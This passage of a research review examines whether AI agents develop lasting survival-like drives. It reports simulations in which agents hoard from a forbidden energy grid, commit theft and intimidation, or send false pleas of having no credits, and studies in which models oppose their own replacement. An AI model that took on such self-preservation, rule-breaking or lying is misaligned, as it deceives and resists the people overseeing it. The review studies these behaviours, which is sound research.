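| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

Scarcity made the first three models worse, but they used the grid heavily even when they needed nothing from it. Under abundance, Gemini's agents took about 247 units from the grid, although the group started with 120 and needed only 50.

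The agents' written reasoning suggests that poor arithmetic contributed to this apparent hoarding. In a run with moderate resources, one Gemini agent called its power "dangerously low" when it had 16 units and at most nine turns left. That would be a mistaken estimate, like Sonnet 4.5's of its remaining tokens, and wouldn't require any lasting urge to accumulate power.

### When thinking costs energy

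In the Energy Society, a model's own words use up its energy. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, had five small open models earn energy over 30 rounds by answering exam questions. Each model paid for the tokens it wrote:

energy spent = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A model that ran out of energy shut down until another model donated some. The prompt described staying active as the main motivation and instructed each model to maximise either its own energy or the group's.

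When each model worked for itself, the largest, Qwen3.5-9B, used about 451 units per round and first shut down after about five rounds on average. Hansen's team also ran a version without the size factor, in which each of that model's tokens used a third as many units, and it used about 153 units per round. That works out to roughly 10,000 tokens per round in both versions. The other four models also wrote about the same amount in both. The models evidently didn't learn to write less under the threat of shutdown, which fits Lamb's finding that Qwen3.5-9B kept to budgets poorly before training.

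Changing the stated goal had a much larger effect. Models working for themselves never donated in the main experiment. When the goal was the group's total, 29 per cent of Gemma4-E4B's actions were donations, mostly to revive the two largest models. It shut down at least once in two of the five runs, which never happened when it worked for itself. If it had a strong drive to keep itself running, its behaviour should have changed less when the instructions changed.

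Halving the number of available questions caused no general collapse. When Hansen's team let models sabotage one another's jobs, only one model did, four times in five runs. When the team removed the record of past rounds from the prompt, the share of hard questions that self-interested models chose rose from 38 to 57 per cent. Their earlier caution therefore seems to have depended on reading about past failures. The team warns that different prompt wording could change the results considerably.

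### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer and much less controlled experiment run by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. They had roles, stored memories and over 120 tools. Their energy fell constantly, and the prompt included the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by persuading the others to vote for their achievements.

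| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four models | 3 | 237 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

The figure for Gemini comes from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*. Those for Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Desmarais's Euronews report, *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. That report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, rather than the paper's 237.

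The towns had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources. But the agents could use the live internet, and most of the models were the companies' cheaper ones. The published figures come from one run per town, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs ended in broadly similar ways. The prompt also encouraged trouble. It listed punching as a way to gain influence, while calling it criminal, and instructed one agent to "manufacture productive conflict".

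The experiment can't show that scarcity caused the crimes, because no town had unlimited energy for comparison. Gemini's agents all survived and committed the most crimes.

The deaths are more informative. At every turn, GPT-5-mini's agents read the warning about dying, yet according to Desmarais they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all were dead within seven days. In Grok's town, an agent with about 15 credits kept begging for one more because it was "dying", but never spent any to recharge. A starving animal would normally eat food in front of it, but this agent said it was in need without doing what would have relieved that need.

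Claude's agents committed no crimes, but they sent 18 messages falsely claiming to have no credits. They lied fewer than 18 times, because a single plea sent to five agents counts as five messages.

### Motives borrowed from human writing

These simulations don't show that training produced a drive. The models' weights didn't change during the experiments, so the models could not have acquired a drive there. The prompt included the current energy level at every step, so the network didn't have to track it internally. The models' training text included many stories in which starving people steal, beg or kill. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing.

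*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a model's apparent wish to continue only reflects how often people write about survival. Longer prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while restrictive prompts reduced it in most. These results show that wording easily changes such talk, but not where the tendency came from. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened a tendency learned from human writing, and prompts could still increase or reduce it.

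*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests self-preservation in agents with tools. It defines self-preservation by behaviour and makes no claim about intent, because an agent that is only playing a character with a survival instinct can still cause real harm.

Mohammadi and Yavari found that describing a motive in a prompt can strongly change a model's behavior. After an agent used the forbidden grid, they added a line to its next prompt saying that it felt guilty and wanted to make amends. Under scarcity, this reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's uses of the grid from 36.0 to 8.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 31.3 to 6.9, although nobody had trained either model to feel guilt. Stating in the original prompt that using the grid brings guilt worked about as well for Gemini (8.5) but much less well for Qwen (20.8). A described motive could act through something like Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" vector,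 but these studies did not look inside the models.

### Separating role-play from a drive

A neutral version of the Sugarscape test would keep every number and change only the words. "Energy" could become "counter B", "attack" could become "transfer all", and an agent whose counter fell below zero would "make no further moves" instead of dying. If GPT-4o then didn't take its neighbour's units, the original wording probably caused the attacks. If it still took them, it might have a drive, or it might just be planning to stay in the game. To tell which, the experimenter could let agents keep moving with a counter below zero and see whether GPT-4o stopped taking units.

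Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" in the prompt with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", but kept the word "die". The agents behaved much as before. When Zhang and colleagues threatened the agent with restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome its user needed fell from 24 to 12 per cent. This suggests that the threat of deletion matters, but the change affected what the agent stood to lose as well as the wording.

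Another control is to swap the model's role. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. Most of the models opposed the upgrade in the first role but supported it in the second more than 40 per cent of the time. A model that favours whichever system the prompt calls "you" seems to be defending an assigned role, since its real situation is the same both times.

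The study also allows a partial comparison of training methods. Two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model, but one had extra reinforcement learning for reasoning. That version showed the bias in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the other. The extra training therefore did not increase the bias and may have reduced it. But the version with extra training also reasons at length before it answers, which could explain the difference by itself. Switching off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B, without changing its weights, raised its rate from 42 to 86 per cent.

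None of the four simulations compared a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. The K2 Team has published copies of its model from each stage of training, which would allow this comparison. Base models often ignore instructions about format, so the experimenter would need to show every copy a few completed turns first. If the copies took their neighbour's units more often after training on long tasks, even when the scenario was described in neutral words, that would be much better evidence for a learned drive than any result from these simulations.

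## Memory and continuous operation as conditions for a lasting drive

An artificial agent has no body that stays hungry from one task to the next, so it has to store a need somewhere else. It could store the need in the network's weights, the activity of its units, the text of its context window or files outside the model.

### Four places to keep a need

| Place | When a task ends | What changes it during use |
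|---|---|---|
| Weights | They survive | Further training |
| Recurrent activity | Usually lost | Every step the agent takes |
| Context window | Usually lost | Every message or tool result |
| Memory files | They survive | Edits by the agent or its software |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They can store a tendency, such as looking for food when energy is low, for as long as the network exists. But they are poorly suited to storing the current level of a need, because most agents' weights stay fixed once training ends. For a need to build up in the weights, training would have to continue during use, strengthening the tendency with each hour of shortage and weakening it after each meal.

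Recurrent activity is well suited to tracking a need that rises and falls. In Cho's forager, one of the two recurrent numbers rose as the agent got hungrier and dropped when it ate. But this activity normally resets with each episode. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the key-value cache, which holds the results of processing earlier text, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) notes that it disappears when the interaction ends. The context window is temporary too. A running count of tokens there can record a growing shortage, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, but only until someone clears the text.

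Memory files are the most practical place for a language-model agent to store the state of a drive, since they last and anything can write to them. However, hunger fades when an animal eats, while a note that money is running out stays in the file until something changes it. *From Recall to Forgetting* treats updating and deleting old information as a separate requirement from recalling it. An agent that recalled well but updated badly might keep economising long after its account was full, and an observer could easily mistake this for hoarding.

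A drive can also depend on more than one of these places. Fixed weights could determine how an agent responds to a shortage, while a file stores the size of the shortage. An agent therefore doesn't need to keep learning to have a lasting drive.

### Learning without resets in Tree Gridworld

Continued learning does change which tendencies survive. In Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues removed the resets between episodes. The agent lived on a 10 × 10 grid with at most ten trees, saw the whole grid, and earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down. With n trees standing, the chance of a new one appearing at each step was

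chance = 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11), but never below 0.000001

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Chopping the last tree earns the agent one point, the same as any other tree, but leaves it with almost nothing to chop for a very long time.

Shah's team ran 256 copies of this world at once, with one policy learning from all of them. At first the agent moved more or less at random and the forests stayed full. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose to a peak, and then it cut down every tree in most of the copies. It then got almost no reward for a long time. If all 256 copies were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere only about once every 3,900 steps, so the agent had very little to learn from. It eventually learned to leave the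 last one to three trees alone, and the forests grew back. Later it chopped no faster than a random agent when six or fewer trees were standing, and much faster when there were seven or more. In other runs, the team set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, and the agent never recovered.

The agent could see the trees at every step, so a fixed rule about how many to leave would produce its final behaviour, even though that behaviour looks like restraint with a setpoint. The experiment gives no evidence of a stored need. Only a tendency in the weights lasted. Without resets, that tendency first led the agent to ruin its environment, and learning from the consequences then corrected it, much as longer episodes stopped Shah's other agents from hoarding shields. Continuous learning can therefore remove a misplaced motive, as long as the agent survives its mistakes and still has something to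 learn from.

### Recurrent memory with a homeostatic reward

An agent can also adapt during use without changing its weights if training has taught it to store what it learns in its recurrent activity. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) combines it with Keramati and Gutkin's reward.

The agent had a single energy level, which had a setpoint of 0 and fell by 0.05 at every step. The agent died if the level moved 1 unit from the setpoint, so one that started at 0 and never ate would last about 20 steps. One of three places held food, and choosing that place gave the agent 0.12 units of energy nine times out of ten. The food had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step, so an agent that survived all 2,000 steps would have to find it again about 20 times.

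Yoshida froze the weights before measuring how long agents survived. Agents that received only their energy level did not survive long, while those that also received their own previous action lived longer. By Yoshida's description, the failing agents had recurrent memory but lacked information about their previous action. An agent that detects a rise in energy but has no record of what it just did can't tell which place held the food. Agents given the last four energy readings did better than agents given one, probably because the reward depends on how the level changes between steps.

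The recurrent activity evidently tracked where the food was, but it didn't have to track hunger, because the energy level was an input at every step. Death also reset both the agent and its world, and there was no second task that a need could carry over to.

An earlier paper, *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024), made the much broader proposal that an agent with recurrent memory and no built-in aim except homeostasis might develop curiosity and other motives by itself. If so, training could produce the kind of drive that designers now add as a bonus. The paper includes no experiment, and Yoshida's later result supports only a small part of the proposal. Searching for food that has moved is a useful foraging skill, but it doesn't show that the agent would explore when it wasn't short of energy.

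### The artificial id

Shkolnikov's "artificial id" would deliberately give an agent a lasting drive. The Freudian terms only label a division of labour. The id is an adaptive component that ranks the agent's current pursuits and can raise, lower or drop any of them. The ego is a language model that plans how to carry out the pursuits the id ranks highest, and the results of its actions become new input to the id. Permissions, records of past actions and hard limits on behaviour stay outside the id, where it cannot change them.

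According to Shkolnikov, people now write most of this control by hand. Developers decide when an agent starts, retries and stops, and their rules can fail if conditions change unexpectedly. Making tasks longer does not solve this. An agent may work for days towards one objective and then end, whereas a persistent agent carries its state into whatever it does next. Shkolnikov expects this difference to matter most where work doesn't divide neatly into separate jobs, such as running physical equipment or defending a computer network.

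The experiment tests a much simpler idea, that useful control can develop without a reward. A small controller with a limited lifetime steered a simulated bacterium around a dish. Its lifetime ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving one replaced it in the same body, so controllers that stayed near food left more copies.

In the first version of the dish, selection unexpectedly produced controllers that pushed steadily backwards. Together with a built-in guidance signal, this held the body just inside the food region. Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, so pushing steadily backwards no longer worked well. In three runs, the new controllers used their food sensors and spent 68 to 86 per cent of the time near food, compared with 40.5 per cent for the best constant push. Reversing the left and right food signals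 cut the time near food to under 1 per cent for controllers that could no longer change. Populations that kept changing recovered to above 40.5 per cent in all three runs.

This is good evidence that a population can adapt after its old behaviour becomes harmful, but weak evidence for a drive like hunger, because no controller could sense how much of its lifetime was left. The controllers responded to signs of food, and selection produced the adaptation. Shkolnikov also did not connect the controller to a language model.

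Shkolnikov acknowledges that a corrupted drive would also persist, but argues that a separate id would be easier to inspect than control scattered across prompts, schedules and memories. That seems plausible for the id itself, but the language model could still bring in motives from human writing, and inspecting the id would not reveal them.

### Whether a drive needs a body that can fail

On another view, a machine needs a stake in its own condition rather than added memory. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued for such a stake and proposed machines that regulate their own bodies and have self-preservation as their overarching goal. They suggested that these machines might acquire a source of motivation similar to feelings.

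The important property is vulnerability, which Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, define as a causal loop in which an agent's internal state affects its ability to maintain that state. In one of their simulations, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move and depends on a partner to feed it. Most computers don't decline in this way. In a Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio said that a computer "is not at risk of dying, provided it has electricity". Someone can switch it off or destroy it, but its ability to function doesn't decline before then.

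An obvious reply is that money could serve the same purpose as a body. Suppose an agent pays for its own computing. With a good model, it spends $10 a day and earns $12, so its savings grow by $2 a day. If its balance falls below $50, it has to use a cheaper model that costs $4 a day but earns only $2, so it loses $2 a day until it is bankrupt. The agent has a strong reason to act before its balance falls that low, just as an animal has to find food before it is too weak to look for it.

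Developers have built agents that need funds to keep running. The blockchain agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) loses a fixed amount from its account every cycle, even if it spends nothing, and stops if the balance falls too low. It can't yet earn enough to cover these losses. An open-source project by a developer called Sigil comes closer to a body that weakens, because the software moves an agent to a less capable model when its credits run low. At zero credits, the agent stops.

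The reply seems right in principle, since vulnerability doesn't require living tissue. It is less clear that a drive requires vulnerability. Cho's forager learned to track hunger and sickness even though neither impaired its ability to act before it died. An agent can have a need without being vulnerable, though vulnerability gives it more reason to deal with a shortage early, which might make a drive easier to learn.

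Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested whether vulnerability helps a network learn. Their network classified handwritten digits, which also affected its learning rate (how much it changes after each example). Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, a program compared how well the network would do on recent images if it accepted or rejected the predicted digit's effect, then chose the better option. A misread digit could therefore damage the network's ability to learn.

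The team repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits to make the task unstable. When they did this every 100 images, the vulnerable network kept improving, while the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance. Without swaps, the vulnerable network did slightly worse than the other. But its advantage under swapping may have come from its adjustable learning rate rather than from the danger of misreading digits. To find out, the team would have had to test a network that chose its learning rate in the same way but could not harm itself by misreading a digit. The program also used a fixed rule to choose the learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show a network learning to protect itself.

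### Six agents that had to pay their way

The most realistic trial of money as a metabolism is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which gave six language-model agents persistent memories, internet access and a budget. Each call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. Every time an agent started up, it read files about its identity and how it should act, and it could rewrite those files.

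One agent, called sami, initially woke every five minutes, which used up most of its daily budget. After Masumori's team lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its description of itself around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The team also reports that agents saved, waited and changed strategy under pressure. These responses lasted across sessions because the files persisted.

The agents were much worse at relieving the shortage. None earned enough to keep going before its starting balance of $600 ran out, so the team began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any agent earned for itself in about twelve weeks was $5, from a stranger who bought sami's book of essays. The team blames the agents' limited ability to direct their own work and websites that shut them out with phone checks and other tests for humans.

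It is hard to say how much the budget motivated the agents. The software's standard instructions told them not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The team deleted this rule and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards, and Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour that emerged by itself.

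Running out of money never changed the models' weights, so the agents could learn from a shortage only through text. A low balance also did not impair a model's reasoning until the money ran out, so this budget was more like Damasio's off switch than like a body that gradually weakens.

### What deployed agents remember

Ordinary agents now have some of the same features. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source platform OpenClaw among agents that keep memories of their users. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, which activates agents on a schedule and adds text files to each new session. These systems store lasting memory as text, and the model's weights normally stay fixed during use.

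Continuous operation is less common, but *Springdrift* (2026) presents software that keeps an agent running with a saved history. The software is meant to make the agent's behavior predictable and easy to inspect over weeks or months. An agent can evidently run continuously without having a drive like hunger.

Memory can keep an agent's aims stable or change them. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a stored statement of the overall goal helps an agent avoid drifting into actions that only make sense locally. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may gradually depart from its instructions because biases have built up in its memory. An agent might also form a habit stored in text, by saving a clumsy workaround and continuing to use it after a better method is available.

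Dabas's team tested whether a user trait stored in memory affects tasks where it doesn't belong. They gave eight models memories of a user's personal life, then had them set up tools for professional work. In one test, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between a quick and a thorough check of a large product catalogue. Other memories described someone who always bought the cheapest option, which could lead an agent to choose a cheaper service or fewer retries.

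With these memories, each model changed between 38 and 83 per cent of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. The effect persisted when ordinary memory software decided what to store and retrieve. That software often dropped the personal context, so a remark about holidays or novels became a general preference.

The team refined the 105 test cases to maximise this effect, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in normal use. When the memories came from a different test case and shared no wording with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 85 per cent of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed 41 per cent.

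A stored preference for saving money can thus affect many unrelated tasks for as long as the memory lasts. In that respect it is more like a drive than most behaviour researchers have seen in language models. But it doesn't track any shortage the agent has, and no amount of money would satisfy it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave that way, so the agent may in effect have been following an instruction.

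### Whether persistence is necessary or sufficient

A lasting drive requires some form of persistence, because a state that disappears with its cue can't affect the next task, but it doesn't require continuous operation. An agent could shut down after every job and save one number, such as its unpaid computing bill, for the next session to read. The need would then persist through the shutdown, much as hunger persists through sleep. The number would be only a record, though, unless a high value also changed the agent's behaviour in jobs where the bill made no difference.

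The frugal memories show that persistence isn't sufficient either. A drive also needs something that raises its level during a shortage and lowers it afterwards, and a network that responds to that level. Current training resets between tasks, so it does little to teach this response. Giving a finished model a memory file adds storage but doesn't train the network to respond. The file may then mostly preserve motives from other sources, such as human writing, the agent's instructions or its user's tastes. For reinforcement learning to teach an agent to manage a lasting need, a single training episode would probably have to include several tasks that share an account.

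Researchers could test whether an agent's thrift is stored in its memory file by swapping files between two copies of the agent. The copies would first do the same jobs, one with plenty of credit and the other nearly bankrupt. Both would then get full accounts, each other's files and an unrelated job that cost nothing. If the thrift moved with the file, it must be stored there. Researchers could then delete every sentence about money or saving to see whether the agent was just following those sentences. In a separate test, they could leave the file intact and add a line saying that the account was now full. Thrift that continued after that would suggest a stored habit rather than a need, which should ease.
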